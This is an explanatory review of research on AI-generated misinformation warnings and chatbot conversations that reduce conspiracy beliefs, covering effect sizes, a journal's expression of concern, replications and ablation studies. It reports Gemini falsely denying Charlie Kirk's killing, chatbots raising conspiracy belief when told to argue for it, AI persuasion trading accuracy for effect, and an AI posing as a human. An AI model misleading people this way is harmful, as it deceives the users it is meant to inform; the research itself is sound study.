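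In the second study, 1,072 people also read that the fact-checker was either 67% or 97% accurate. The lower figure was close to the 70% that participants in the first study had expected on average, though individual guesses ran from 0 to 100%. People who read the higher figure believed the claim less, by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and their politics made less difference. Each extra point on a scale combining support for gun control with liberal views went with 0.43 points more belief in the claim when the stated accuracy was 67%, and 0.28 points more when it was 97%.

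Amaddio and colleagues did not include a group that saw the claim without a correction, so supporters of gun control may have believed it more at the end only because they believed it more from the start. The researchers' earlier data partly fill this gap. Among roughly 1,500 people who saw no correction, the correlation between support for gun control and belief in the claim was 0.44. After the correction, it was 0.34 with the 67% fact-checker and 0.23 with the 97% one. Comparing separate samples is risky, but this suggests that the correction brought the two camps closer together rather than entrenching them.

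The 97% figure was invented. A developer could get the same benefit by exaggerating a tool's accuracy, but that would presumably make its mistakes more persuasive too. A developer who honestly admits to 67% accuracy gives people an excuse to ignore the corrections they dislike. Participants also rated the fact-checker as less reliable when it contradicted their politics. One such rating does little harm, but a user might stop reading the corrections after months of unwelcome ones.

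How people receive a correction probably matters too. In a 2021 Twitter field experiment, Mosleh and colleagues found that people who had shared false political news went on to share more low-quality, partisan and toxic content after another user corrected them in a reply. Such a reply embarrasses someone in public much more than a label on a post does, but the experiment may still be a better guide than a paid survey to how people would react to an unwanted tool on their own phones. Khatiwada, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *I Started to Actually Develop Confidence*, note that platforms' measures against misinformation can provoke resistance when users find them opaque or paternalistic. The label experiments could hardly detect such resentment, because their participants had agreed to take part and would be finished within minutes.

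### Do unlabelled posts start to look verified?

If some false posts carry warnings, readers may assume that posts without them have passed a check. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues named this the implied truth effect in 2020. They found that warnings on some false headlines made people rate the headlines without warnings as more accurate. *Responses to digital disinformation as part of hybrid threats*, a systematic review, explains that this happens because a missing warning could mean either that a headline passed a check or that nobody has checked it.

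Whether readers are right to trust a post more because it has no warning depends on how many posts are checked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 1,000 posts are false. Human fact-checkers have time to check 200 posts, chosen at random, and label the 20 false ones they find. Of the 980 unlabelled posts, 80 are false, or about 8%, barely below the original 10%. A reader who assumes that unlabelled posts have been verified is making a serious mistake. Now suppose an AI checks all 1,000 posts and labels 80 of the 100 false ones, with no false positives. Only 20 of the 920 unlabelled posts are false, or about 2%, so readers are right to trust them more.

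So wide coverage, the main attraction of AI warnings, would also reduce this problem. It would not remove it, because the falsehoods that a tool misses are likely to be the subtle ones, such as a faulty inference from a correct statistic. If the man with the flu post had a tool that flagged crude hoaxes every day but not that post, he might trust the post more than he would have without the tool.

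One remedy is to label true posts as well. When Pennycook and colleagues marked some true headlines as verified, the implied truth effect disappeared, because readers could see that an unmarked headline had not been checked. AI could label far more posts than human fact-checkers can, and results from He and colleagues suggest that this would raise trust in true news. But a tool that endorses posts will sometimes endorse false ones, and in the same experiments these mistaken endorsements increased people's trust in the false posts. A "not checked" mark would be safer, although readers would soon tire of a page full of them.

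### What months of ordinary reading might do

In the experiments by DeVerna and colleagues and by Lu and colleagues, half of the headlines were false. The share is far lower in ordinary life, as the 2020 Facebook data showed. Someone who sees one warning a week may take it more seriously than someone who sees ten in 20 minutes, or may not notice it. Participants in an experiment also have to judge how accurate every headline is, which gives them a reason to read the label that people scrolling through a feed don't have.

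Trials on real platforms suggest that effects can be much smaller there than in surveys. Glauser describes a study of advertisements that asked people to consider accuracy before sharing. Among Facebook users who had previously shared misinformation, the advertisements reduced such sharing by 2.6%, in a trial with 33 million users. On Twitter the reduction was up to 6.3%. These figures can't be compared directly with Martel and Rand's 25%, because the advertisements were general reminders rather than warnings about a particular post, and the Facebook trial tracked behaviour for only an hour. But they are still a reason to doubt that survey results will carry over in full.

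Few experiments check whether the effect lasts. Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues (2021), in *Timing matters when correcting fake news*, showed people 36 headlines with "true" or "false" tags that appeared just before, during or just after reading. A week later the participants rated the same headlines again without tags. Tags shown just after reading improved these later ratings the most. This counts against marking a claim while the person is still reading it, though a tool could easily delay the label by a few seconds.

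People can also remember that one headline was false without getting better at spotting others. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (2025) followed people over four weeks of conversations with an AI about news. Their accuracy rose by 21% while they had its help, but by the fourth week their unaided judgement was 15.3% worse than at the start. Labels might have a different effect from conversations. If they also make people dependent, a tool could improve someone's beliefs while it runs but leave them worse off without it, for example in a phone app it can't reach.

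Tests of complete browser tools have not settled these questions. Khatiwada and colleagues built a dashboard that shows signs of bias and the quality of sources beside a news article, and tried it in a laboratory with 100 people, mostly aged 18 to 34. Those who had the dashboard interacted more with the articles, ran more web searches and felt more confident in judging credibility. The extra searches are encouraging, because checking other sources is a good habit, but greater confidence is only useful if the judgements are also better. The researchers call their findings indicative rather than definitive evidence of cause and effect. Sallami and Aïmeur tested their extension, Aletheia, with 250 people, but they were evaluating the user experience.

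*Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) describes a better method, in which browser plug-ins add warnings to posts in a person's real feed, decide at random which people or posts get them, and record what the person clicks, likes and shares. Such an experiment could run for months and show whether people get used to the warnings. It would measure changes in belief only if the researchers also surveyed the participants, and it can include only people who agree to install the plug-in. The NewsGuard field experiment with site ratings had a related problem, since most participants rarely or never visited unreliable sites. Platforms could randomize warnings across all their users, including those who would never install anything, but Martel told Glauser that at present there seems to be "no corporate will to invest heavily" in such work.

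## Can a conversation with an AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories?

Arguing with a chatbot about a conspiracy theory moderately reduces people's belief in it, on average. In experiments, people rated a theory they believed on a scale from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Their ratings typically fell by 7 to 17 points more if they argued with a chatbot about the theory than if they chatted with an AI about something else. Most of those who argued about the theory still thought it was more likely true than false. These experiments were a harder test than the ones on warnings, because participants defended a belief they already held instead of rating headlines that researchers picked. But one group of researchers ran most of these experiments, and it has had to correct its best-known study.

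### The original experiments

Most of this work follows a method that Costello, Pennycook and Rand introduced in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (*Science*, 2024). They ran two experiments with American adults from a paid online panel. Participants described a conspiracy theory they found credible and the evidence or events that had led them to believe it. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, condensed each description into one sentence, called the focal belief, and participants rated how confident they were that it was true. The researchers excluded anyone who did not describe an actual conspiracy theory, rated their confidence below 50 or said the AI had summarized their belief wrongly.

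The researchers randomly assigned 60% of the remaining participants to a debunking dialogue. They gave GPT-4 Turbo each person's explanation and rating, and instructed it to persuade that person that the theory was unsupported. The AI replied to the person's evidence and the person wrote back, for three rounds that took 8.4 minutes on average. The other 40%, the control group, chatted with the AI about firefighters, the American medical system or whether dogs are better than cats. All participants knew they were talking to an AI, and all rated the same sentence again at the end.

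The study had some participants chat about unrelated topics because people's ratings can change on their own. Some people who rate their belief in a theory at 85 are more credulous than usual that day and would say 80 if asked again, whatever happened in between. Because the study admitted only people who rated their belief at 50 or above, these changes would lower the average rating even without debunking. They should affect both groups equally, so the effect of the debunking is the difference between the two groups.

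That difference was 16.8 points in the first experiment. Participants had rated 15 well-known theories before naming their own, which might have suggested ideas to them. The second experiment left out that questionnaire, and the difference was 12.3 points. In a smaller test with less attentive participants from another panel, it was 11 points. The dialogues also worked on theories that are still politically contested, with a difference of 10.6 points for claims of fraud in the 2020 presidential election and 11.8 for theories about COVID-19.

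Persuading people is an improvement only if what the AI tells them is true. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of its claims, from sample conversations on 11 kinds of theory, and rated 127 true and one misleading. About 1% of participants had named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK-Ultra, the CIA's secret experiments on human subjects. The dialogue did not significantly lower their belief, but there were only about 25 of them, far too few to show that the AI reliably leaves true beliefs intact.

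### What "about 20%" means

The usual summary of the study is that the conversations reduced belief by about 20%. This means that the average rating fell by about a fifth of its starting value, not that one believer in five gave up the theory. Someone whose rating fell by 20% from 80, slightly above the point marked "probably true", would end at 64, which is still on the believing side. In the first experiment, ratings fell by 21.4% in the debunking group and 1.0% in the control group. In the second, they fell by 19.4% and 2.9%.

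The average drop in belief doesn't show how many people came to doubt the theory. If ten people all start at 80, their average falls to 64 whether each of them drops 16 points or four drop to 40 and six don't move at all. It is therefore useful to also look at the share of people who crossed the middle of the scale. In the first experiment, 27.4% of the debunking group ended below 50, compared with 2.4% of the control group. So roughly one more person in four came to think the theory was probably false in the debunking group than in the control group.

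People usually have little invested in a headline they have just read, so the larger percentage for fact-checkers' labels doesn't mean that labels work better.

### The correction

After the article appeared, Costello and his co-authors learned that others could not easily reproduce some of its numbers from the public data. They investigated and found two faults, which Phelan, the communications director of the *Science* journals, describes in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. The screening rules in the article did not consistently match those in the published analysis code, and an error in merging code had spliced extraneous rows into the public dataset. In June 2026 *Science* issued an expression of concern, which alerts readers to a problem while the editors are still evaluating it.

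By then the researchers had rerun the analysis from the raw data. They reported that the new results matched the old ones in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. In Retraction Watch's article *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, Costello said that none of the findings or conclusions would change.

In September 2026 the researchers posted corrected data in the study's public archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. After correct screening, the first experiment has 748 participants, down from 774 in the article, and the second has 1,346. The primary analyses cover the 2,044 people who gave ratings both before and after the conversation. The original abstract gave a total of 2,190. The archive still reports a reduction in belief of about 20%. The differences of 16.8 and 12.3 points and the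 other detailed results above come from the article before the correction, so the corrected values may differ somewhat.

The faults were real, but they probably don't undermine the main result. The reanalysis includes only about 7% fewer people, and removing that many could not by itself erase an average difference of this size. The researchers did the reanalysis themselves, although they have posted the code and data others would need to check it. Even a clean reanalysis can only show that the original participants changed as the article said, and new experiments would be needed to test whether other people would change too.

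### The same team's later experiments

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) repeated the test in *Just the Facts* with a newer model, GPT-5.2, and 903 people who believed a conspiracy theory. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the full debunking dialogue and by 1.4 points after an unrelated chat. Among people whose belief started above 50, 23% ended below 50 after the debunking dialogue, compared with 1.5% after the unrelated chat.

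Another experiment in the same paper, with 1,290 people, tested whether the way of measuring belief had created the effect. In the original method, people rated the theory just after writing out their evidence for it, and the writing might itself have shifted the rating. The sentence they rated also often included that evidence, so a person could lower the rating because one detail had turned out to be wrong, while believing the theory as firmly as before. The researchers had some people rate the theory before writing about the evidence, and gave others a sentence that left the evidence out. Belief fell by 10.3 points in the first group and 13.3 in the second, compared with 10.9 with the original method. The experiment was too small to detect modest differences, but it makes it unlikely that the measurement method produced most of the effect.

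Belief in conspiracy theories about Jews seems harder to reduce, because the theories are centuries old and often go together with prejudice. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, a team that includes Costello, Pennycook and Rand, studied such beliefs in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*. The report is hosted by the Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism. In January 2025 the researchers asked Americans to rate six of these theories, for example that powerful Jewish families manipulate world events. The 1,224 people who rated at least one theory above 50 entered the experiment, and some of them talked with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, about the theory they had rated highest.

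One comparison group only chatted about working from home. A second had the same chat and then read a message saying that an AI had judged their belief to be a conspiracy theory and that such theories are dangerous. The debunking dialogue lowered belief by 13.1 points more than the chat alone and by 9.3 points more than the chat with the message. The first figure is close to the results for ordinary conspiracy theories, so argument could weaken belief in these theories too, despite their age and links to prejudice.

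New theories pose a different problem, because nobody has had time to collect the evidence against them. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) studied two such cases in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*. They ran one experiment 3 to 11 days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, with 472 people who held conspiratorial views about it. They ran the other 6 to 8 days after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, with 1,042 people. Some participants discussed their theory with a version of Google's Gemini, some read a list of 15 sourced facts about the event, and some debated cats versus dogs with the AI.

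The debunking dialogue lowered belief by 7.0 points more than the unrelated chat in the Trump experiment, and by 7.5 points more in the Kirk experiment. It lowered belief by 5.6 and 6.5 points more than the list of facts, respectively. More people quit the debunking chats than the other tasks, and the researchers counted the beliefs of those who quit as unchanged. In the Trump experiment, the AI had few facts about the gunman. It relied less on evidence than in conversations about older theories, and more on advice to be cautious while so little was known.

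These effects are about half the size of those for established theories. Lack of evidence may explain only part of the difference. The researchers also included people whose answers were only possibly conspiratorial. Average belief across the conspiracy questions started at about 64, compared with about 81 in *Just the Facts*, so it had less room to fall.

In the Kirk experiment, Gemini also wrongly claimed in 34 conversations that Kirk had not been murdered, presumably because the killing was too recent to be in its training data. Seven of these conversations were with people in the main analysis. Leaving the 34 conversations out did not change the immediate results much. But a person who already suspects a cover-up could reasonably take such a denial as evidence of one, so a tool for breaking news would need a reliable way to look up what has happened.

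### What other researchers have found

Researchers outside this group have tested the method less often. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the 2024 results in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College. This is encouraging, but the article gives no figures for either experiment, so it is unclear whether the effects were as large as the original ones.

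*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), by a team at universities in the Netherlands and Germany, reports a more detailed test. The team suspected that the original study had been too easy. Its most common topic, at about 15% of conversations, was the assassination of John F. Kennedy, in which few people today have a personal stake, while health theories made up only about 8%. So the team recruited people in the United States and Britain who had negative attitudes towards the COVID-19 vaccine, and had them discuss a conspiracy theory about the disease with Claude Sonnet 4. They registered their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. The final sample was 554 people.

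When participants knew they were talking to an AI, their belief fell 7.9 points more than in a control group that chatted about the fire department. About 12% of them ended with a belief score below 50, compared with fewer than 1% of the control group. A different team, using a different model, therefore also found the effect, on a subject that could affect people's own health, but at roughly half to two-thirds of its original size.

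Other participants believed that they were talking to a journalist, a communication student or a trainee social worker. The messages came from the same AI, with artificial delays and occasional spelling mistakes, and belief fell by 13.8 points more than in the control group. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had made a similar comparison for conspiracy theories in general and found that the label made no meaningful difference. Ballot and colleagues removed 87 people who doubted that their partner was human. If those people were also harder to persuade, removing them made the "human" conversations look more effective than they were. Either way, a tool that discloses that it is an AI would probably have an effect closer to 7.9 points.

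The vaccine sceptics in this experiment are the most similar to the man with the flu post, although he isn't a conspiracy theorist and might need only a short note. These results would apply to him more directly if he came to believe that doctors were hiding the truth about the vaccine.

In *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks*, Meyer, Enders and colleagues (2024) tested a chatbot based on street epistemology, a style of conversation that explores how someone came to a belief instead of arguing against it. The chatbot asked people for their reasons for believing a conspiracy theory and then discussed their reservations about it, without offering any facts. Two other groups reflected without a chatbot, one on their reasons and the other on their reservations. All the participants had rated their belief between 6 and 9 on a scale from 0 to 10, so everyone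 had at least a little doubt.

Belief fell in all three groups, and the chatbot did not do significantly better than reflection without it. A fourth group reflected on their reservations about ordinary claims, such as that spicy food is good for the metabolism, and their belief in those claims fell by about as much. If questioning lowers confidence in ordinary claims as much as in conspiracy theories, it makes people less certain but no better at telling true from false. The most conspiracy-minded participants, whom policymakers most want to reach, did not change on average.

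This result doesn't contradict the experiments with debunking dialogues, because Meyer and colleagues' chatbot was not meant to supply evidence. It does show that a conversation with an AI is not always better than something much simpler. Meyer and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Altay and colleagues, in which a chatbot that argued for the safety of genetically modified food had no more effect than a list of the same arguments. In the experiments about Trump and Kirk, the dialogue did work better than a list, but the list gave everyone the same facts, whatever their theory.

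There is also some evidence from unpaid participants. Costello and his colleagues put their chatbot on a public website, DebunkBot, and gave the data to Justin Dollman, who had no part in the original study. In *Debunkbot Analysis* (Dollman, 2025), 61% of users became less certain of their theory, 23% did not change and 17% became more certain. The 17% is not clear evidence of a backfire effect, because some people would give a higher rating the second time even after an unrelated chat, and the website had no control group to show how many. Some users were probably joking or trying to beat the bot, and Dollman also counted people who had never believed the theory they entered.

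The users were also an odd group for studying belief in conspiracy theories. About 68% leaned towards the Democrats, and more had a doctorate than had only a high-school diploma. Around a third of those who finished chose not to share their data, and Dollman notes that people wary enough to refuse are the ones researchers would most like to study. The website figures therefore usefully show what happens when a debunking chatbot is opened to the public, but they can't confirm the size of the effect.

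### Are participants just being agreeable?

When a chatbot spends eight minutes arguing against a conspiracy theory, participants can fairly easily tell that the researchers hope their belief will fall. Some might lower their rating to be helpful or to avoid looking foolish, without changing their minds, which psychologists call a demand effect. Comparing them with people who chatted about an unrelated topic, such as firefighters, can't rule this out, because those people have no reason to think anyone wants a lower rating.

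Rabb and colleagues included the message about dangerous conspiracy theories for this reason. It makes clear that the researchers disapprove of the person's belief but gives no argument against it. The figures imply that the message lowered belief by about 4 points more than the unrelated chat did, while the full dialogue lowered it by 13. If the message created as much pressure to please as the dialogue, this pressure would explain less than a third of the dialogue's effect. But the dialogue may have created more pressure, because many people find it easier to give way after a long, polite discussion than after one blunt message.

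Two results from *Just the Facts* help show whether participants were just being obliging. Some were told beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds. If people were being obliging, this should have increased the fall in belief, but belief fell by 9.1 points, compared with 10.9 under the usual instructions. This is only weak evidence, since the AI's aim soon becomes clear anyway. The second result is more convincing: when the researchers told the AI to persuade people without using facts or arguments, belief fell by only 3.8 points. These participants had much the same reasons to be obliging, since they also had a full conversation with an AI that was plainly trying to change their minds.

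The researchers also reply that many people still give lower ratings weeks later, when anyone who was only being polite would have to remember what the researchers had wanted. A few people might remember their earlier answer and want to seem consistent, but this probably doesn't explain most of the effect. Costello, Rabb and colleagues also cite earlier studies that found little sign of demand effects in anonymous online experiments.

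This suggests that agreeableness accounts for a few points at most. The remaining change isn't necessarily due to good reasoning. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* that belief in a conspiracy theory also rises when researchers instruct a chatbot to argue for it.

### How long the change lasts

In the first of the original experiments, Costello and colleagues contacted participants again after 10 days and after two months. Average belief in the focal theory had not changed significantly since the end of the conversation. About 14% of people did not complete the follow-up, but even if all of them had returned to their starting belief, the difference from the control group would have been 12.7 points. The change lasted even though participants had presumably spent those two months with their usual friends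 and news sources.

More of the effect faded in the study of antisemitic theories. Of its 1,224 participants, 896 answered a follow-up survey five to six weeks later. Average belief in the debunking group had fallen from 82.3 to 67.4 during the experiment and then risen to 70.3, so about four-fifths of the fall remained. But the control group had also become less sure by then. The researchers' main estimate, which compares how much each person's rating changed on the day with how much it had changed by the follow-up, suggests that only 49% of the effect was left. The lower figure is the safer guide to the conversation's own effect, because some of the remaining fall would apparently have happened without it.

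It is not clear why one study found almost no fading and the other found substantial fading. People who believe antisemitic theories may hear them again more often, or the difference in statistical methods may explain much of the gap. Ballot and colleagues did not follow up their participants. There is also no direct evidence on whether the effect fades for theories about new events, because the later surveys in the Trump and Kirk experiments asked about other events.

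### Effects beyond the focal belief

A conversation about one theory may make people a little more sceptical of others. In the first of the original experiments, the AI did not try to change belief in other theories, but average belief in the 15 well-known theories fell by 3.1 points in the debunking group and rose by 1.6 in the control group. Two months later, the debunking group's average was still 2.5 points below its starting level.

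The evidence is mixed on whether a debunking dialogue protects people against conspiracy theories about later events. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, police charged another man with attempting to assassinate him, and 270 of the earlier participants answered questions about it. Those who had had the debunking dialogue had about half the odds of believing that the truth would stay hidden from most people. After Kirk's death, the researchers repeated the test with a larger group and a preregistered plan. When a gunman attacked a Mormon church in Michigan, 872 participants answered a survey about the shooting, and the earlier dialogue had made no significant difference to their conspiracy beliefs about it. Belief in other popular conspiracy theories was 3.3 points lower among those who had had the dialogue, but this difference shrank and lost statistical significance once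 the researchers adjusted for who had come back. The preregistered test deserves more weight, so there is little reason to expect one conversation to protect people against the next theory.

There is even less evidence on whether these conversations change what people do. In the second of the original experiments, people who had the debunking dialogue said they were more willing to unfollow social media accounts that promoted their theory. They were not significantly less willing to join a protest in support of it, though few had been willing to begin with. Both results are about intentions, which are much easier to change than habits.

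Attitudes towards Jews did not improve on average after the dialogues about antisemitic theories. But among the 266 people who started with an unfavourable view, they improved by 7.3 points more than in the control group on a 100-point scale. A month later, a simple comparison with the control group no longer showed a significant difference in this subgroup, perhaps because it was so small.

The Kirk experiment also measured how far people thought violence by their own political side was justified. Average support was about 12 out of 100 after both the debunking dialogue and the chat about cats and dogs. Support that low had little room to fall. To learn whether a dialogue could make a dangerous person less dangerous, researchers would have to recruit people who already favour violence, and an ordinary online panel contains few of them.

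## Why do these conversations work, and for whom do they work least?

Debunking dialogues seem to work mainly because the chatbot gives people evidence and reasoning that bear directly on what they believe. Friendliness and length matter much less, and a single written message can produce most of the effect. The effect is smaller for people who distrust AI, and probably for people who consider the belief important, but it doesn't disappear in either group.

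### Removing one ingredient at a time

A chatbot that argues against a conspiracy theory presents facts, but it is also patient, polite and apparently neutral, and it writes far more than most people would. Any of these features could explain why it persuades people. In the first experiment of *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues changed one feature at a time and checked whether belief fell less, as it should if that feature is essential.

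The 1,290 participants each had three rounds of conversation with GPT-4 about a theory they believed. About a quarter had the usual debunking dialogue, which served as the baseline, and the rest had altered versions. Two of those versions changed only how the researchers measured belief. The table shows the others. Its last column covers people who leaned towards believing the theory at the start, with scores above 50 on the 100-point scale.

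| Version of the dialogue | Average fall in belief (points) | Share of believers who ended below 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10.9 | 16.5% |
| AI instructed to inform, not persuade | 11.6 | 17.5% |
| Participants told it was a debate | 11.9 | 15.0% |
| Participants told of the AI's aim | 9.1 | 14.8% |
| Shorter replies | 13.8 | 19.5% |
| No facts or reasoning | 3.8 | 5.7% |

Only the version without facts or reasoning did clearly worse than the baseline. The researchers planned these comparisons in advance, but the groups were small. Each comparison could reliably detect only differences of at least about six or seven points, which is more than half of the baseline effect. Telling people the AI's aim might reduce the effect by a couple of points, and shorter replies might not really be better. The results make it unlikely that any of the other features accounts for most of the effect.

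The instructions for the version without facts also banned reasoning and alternative explanations, so the test did not fully isolate the effect of facts. The AI could say little except that the theory was false, so it relied on stories, analogies and appeals to feeling. It told someone who believed that the Illuminati run the world that world events are like a potluck dinner with thousands of guests and no coordination. About 24% of participants in this group complained that the AI was superficial or off the point, compared with 4% in the other groups. Some of the lost effect may therefore have come from the AI seeming to dodge the question, and a more skilful emotional appeal might have worked better.

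A much larger experiment tested other styles of persuasion more fairly. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue with nearly 77,000 British adults about 707 political issues. They randomly instructed the chatbots to use one of several strategies, including storytelling and appeals to people's moral values, or simply to be as persuasive as possible. The instruction to provide facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the instruction simply to be persuasive. Moral appeals moved them less than either. The experiment covered political opinions rather than conspiracy theories, but it also suggests that evidence persuades people better than the alternatives.

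### Are more facts better?

If facts persuade people, a chatbot might persuade best by giving as many as possible. Hackenburg and colleagues found some support for this. Across the strategies, each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The claims did not have to be true, and the methods that made the chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

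The results for conspiracy theories suggest that the relevance of the claims matters more than their number. The shorter replies contained about a third fewer factual claims than the baseline, 18 per conversation instead of 26, and showed no sign of a weaker effect. When Costello and colleagues sorted the claims from both of their experiments by type, the number of specific, checkable facts in a conversation did not predict how much belief fell. Belief fell further when more of the claims described what would have to be true if the theory were right, for example that thousands of people would have had to keep a faked moon landing secret for over 50 years. It fell less when more of the claims were moral or political.

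The researchers did this analysis after the experiments, and it can't establish cause. The AI may have had better arguments against the weaker theories. That would still fit the idea that evidence is what changes people's minds, and so does another of their results. They had a different AI model rate how true each participant's theory was. In the first experiment, belief in theories rated false or mostly false fell by 13.4 points after the baseline dialogue, compared with 11.0 for all theories. If the chatbot had persuaded by charm alone, it should have done equally well against partly true theories.

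Participants' own explanations also suggest that evidence mattered. About 35% of those whose AI could use evidence mentioned its facts, logic or counterarguments approvingly, compared with 5% of those whose AI could not. But people don't always know why they changed their minds, and they may credit the facts rather than the AI's friendliness because that is more flattering.

### One message instead of a conversation

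The second experiment in *Just the Facts* produced the most important result for AI warnings. It used the newer model GPT-5.2 and compared the full dialogue with a single message. In the single-message condition, participants still described their theory and their reasons for believing it, but the AI replied to those reasons only once.

Compared with a chat about something unrelated, the message lowered belief by 10.4 points and the dialogue by 13.2. The message therefore had an estimated 79% of the dialogue's effect, with a plausible range of 58% to 101%. The dialogue is probably somewhat better, but the planned comparison between the two fell just short of statistical significance.

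People are also less likely to give up on the message. About 5% of those assigned to the dialogue dropped out after starting it, compared with under 1% of those assigned to the message. If everyone who dropped out kept their original belief, the message had about 82% of the dialogue's effect.

Hackenburg and colleagues found something similar on political issues. Conversations were 41% more persuasive than a static 200-word message with one model and 52% with another, so the message had about two-thirds to 70% of the conversation's effect. Both studies suggest that most of the benefit doesn't require the person to argue back.

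This is the closest evidence so far that a written correction could weaken an established belief. But the message in *Just the Facts* differed from a warning on an article in several ways:

- The AI knew what the person believed and why, because the person had just written it down. A warning tool usually knows only what is on the page.
- The message contained about 19 factual claims on average, far more than fit in a note on X.
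- The participants were being paid to take part, whereas someone scrolling through a feed can ignore a note.
- Writing out their reasons may have prepared participants to reconsider them. Every version of the experiment included this step before the AI replied, so the results can't show what would happen without it.

The first difference, tailoring, may matter most, but *Just the Facts* can't show how much it contributed because no group read a general message about the theory. Other experiments give conflicting hints. In the Trump and Kirk experiments, the standard list of facts lowered belief by only about one point more than an unrelated chat, which suggests that a correction has to address the person's own version of the theory. But Hackenburg and colleagues found that giving the AI personal information, including people's explanations of their own views, added less than one point.

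These results may be compatible. The political chatbots argued about the exact statement that participants had rated, so their arguments were relevant without any information about the person. The list of facts about the Trump shooting had to serve people with many different theories. If the results are compatible, a warning must answer the right claim but may not need much information about the reader. The flu post, for example, includes the statistic it relies on, so a note can answer it without the man typing anything. But if he distrusts the vaccine because his sister fell ill after having it, the note won't address his reason, while a chatbot could ask him why he distrusts it.

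It is also unclear how long the effect of a single message lasts. Costello and colleagues measured belief only immediately after the message, and the follow-ups in their earlier studies tested the effect of full dialogues.

### Does it matter that the speaker is an AI?

People might trust a chatbot because they see it as politically neutral, or they might find it less embarrassing to back down in front of a machine. Boissin and colleagues tested this by telling some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an "expert". All of them talked to GPT-4o, for two rounds. About half believed a conspiracy theory, and the rest held some other belief that experts reject, such as a pseudoscientific claim about disease.

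Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points and belief in the other claims by about 5, with no detectable difference between the two descriptions of the speaker. Giving the AI a more human tone made no detectable difference either. The researchers preregistered the experiment. Its main weakness is that 21% of the people told they were talking to an expert suspected an AI. Another 45% later wrote something that showed they thought the speaker was human, and the rest wrote too little to tell. People in this group were also more likely to drop out. Neither problem seems to have hidden a large difference, since the result held when the researchers excluded those who suspected an AI and when they counted dropouts as unchanged.

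If the identity of the speaker doesn't matter, a person with the same facts should be just as persuasive as a chatbot against a conspiracy theory. According to Dolan (2025), in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, Boissin told PsyPost as much, but added that assembling so much information in real time is extremely difficult for a human. Few people have a friend who is that well informed. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), a set of experiments with 6,923 people on other kinds of persuasion, found that AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and world-championship debaters, even when the humans chose their issues and did research beforehand.

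In the experiment by Ballot and colleagues with vaccine sceptics, belief fell nearly twice as far when people thought they were talking to a human as when they thought they were talking to an AI. The researchers had predicted the opposite. Participants rated the AI as less neutral than the supposed human and as more of a threat to their freedom to decide for themselves. In a statistical model, the difference in perceived neutrality accounted for 3.9 of the 5.9 points that separated the two groups. But participants gave these ratings after the conversation, so some may have rated their partner more favourably because they had been persuaded.

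Ballot and colleagues suggest that people are warier of AI on health matters, and that attitudes to chatbots may have worsened since the earlier experiment. The supposed humans in their experiment may also have seemed less threatening than an "expert". Neither experiment suggests that people change their minds because the speaker is an AI, and on health, labelling the speaker as an AI may make it less persuasive. A tool could sometimes persuade more people by posing as a human, but that would be deception and would need a separate moral defence.

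### How many people stop believing

In the two experiments in *Just the Facts*, 17% and 23% of believers ended below the midpoint of the scale after the baseline dialogue, and 17% did after the single message. Compared with the unrelated chat, the dialogue with the newer model moved roughly one extra person in five from thinking the theory was probably true to thinking it was probably false. The message moved about one extra person in six or seven.

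So at least three-quarters of believers in each group did not end up on the disbelieving side. After the full dialogue with GPT-5.2, the average rating was 66, closer to "probably true" than to "uncertain".

The firmest believers changed by about as many points as everyone else, so they remained much more confident in the theory. A 14-point drop takes someone from 60 to 46, where they think the theory is more likely false than true, but it takes someone at 98 only to 84, where they are still nearly sure. The average drop could therefore be misleading if the aim is to stop people acting on a dangerous belief, since the people who are surest may be the most likely to act.

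### Who changes least

Costello and colleagues also looked for kinds of people for whom the dialogue or the message worked less well. They did all of these analyses after the fact, without registering them in advance, so the results are weaker evidence than the comparisons between versions.

The table gives estimates from the second experiment. "Low" and "high" mean one standard deviation below and above the average, which is fairly low or high but not extreme. Each figure shows how much more belief fell than it did in the group that had the unrelated chat.

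| Characteristic | Dialogue: low | Dialogue: high | Message: low | Message: high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of the belief to the person | 15.8 | 11.0 | 14.6 | 6.7 |
| Agreement among friends and family | 14.3 | 10.7 | 13.3 | 6.0 |
| Had found earlier counterarguments weak | 16.4 | 9.4 | 12.8 | 7.8 |
| Trust in AI | 11.3 | 15.2 | 8.7 | 11.9 |

All the figures are above zero, so none of these characteristics made people immune. But the single message had less than half as much effect on beliefs that were important to people, or that their friends shared, as on other beliefs. The dialogue's effect shrank less. This difference between the dialogue and the message could easily be due to chance. If it is real, perhaps people with a lot invested in a belief have an objection ready, which a dialogue can answer but a single message can't. Warnings would then be weakest for the people who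 are hardest to persuade.

The number of counterarguments people remembered hearing made almost no difference, but whether they had found those arguments weak did. This fits the idea that people respond to good evidence they haven't met before. It could also mean that some people dismiss whatever they are told, or that some of the theories were closer to the truth and the arguments against them were weak.

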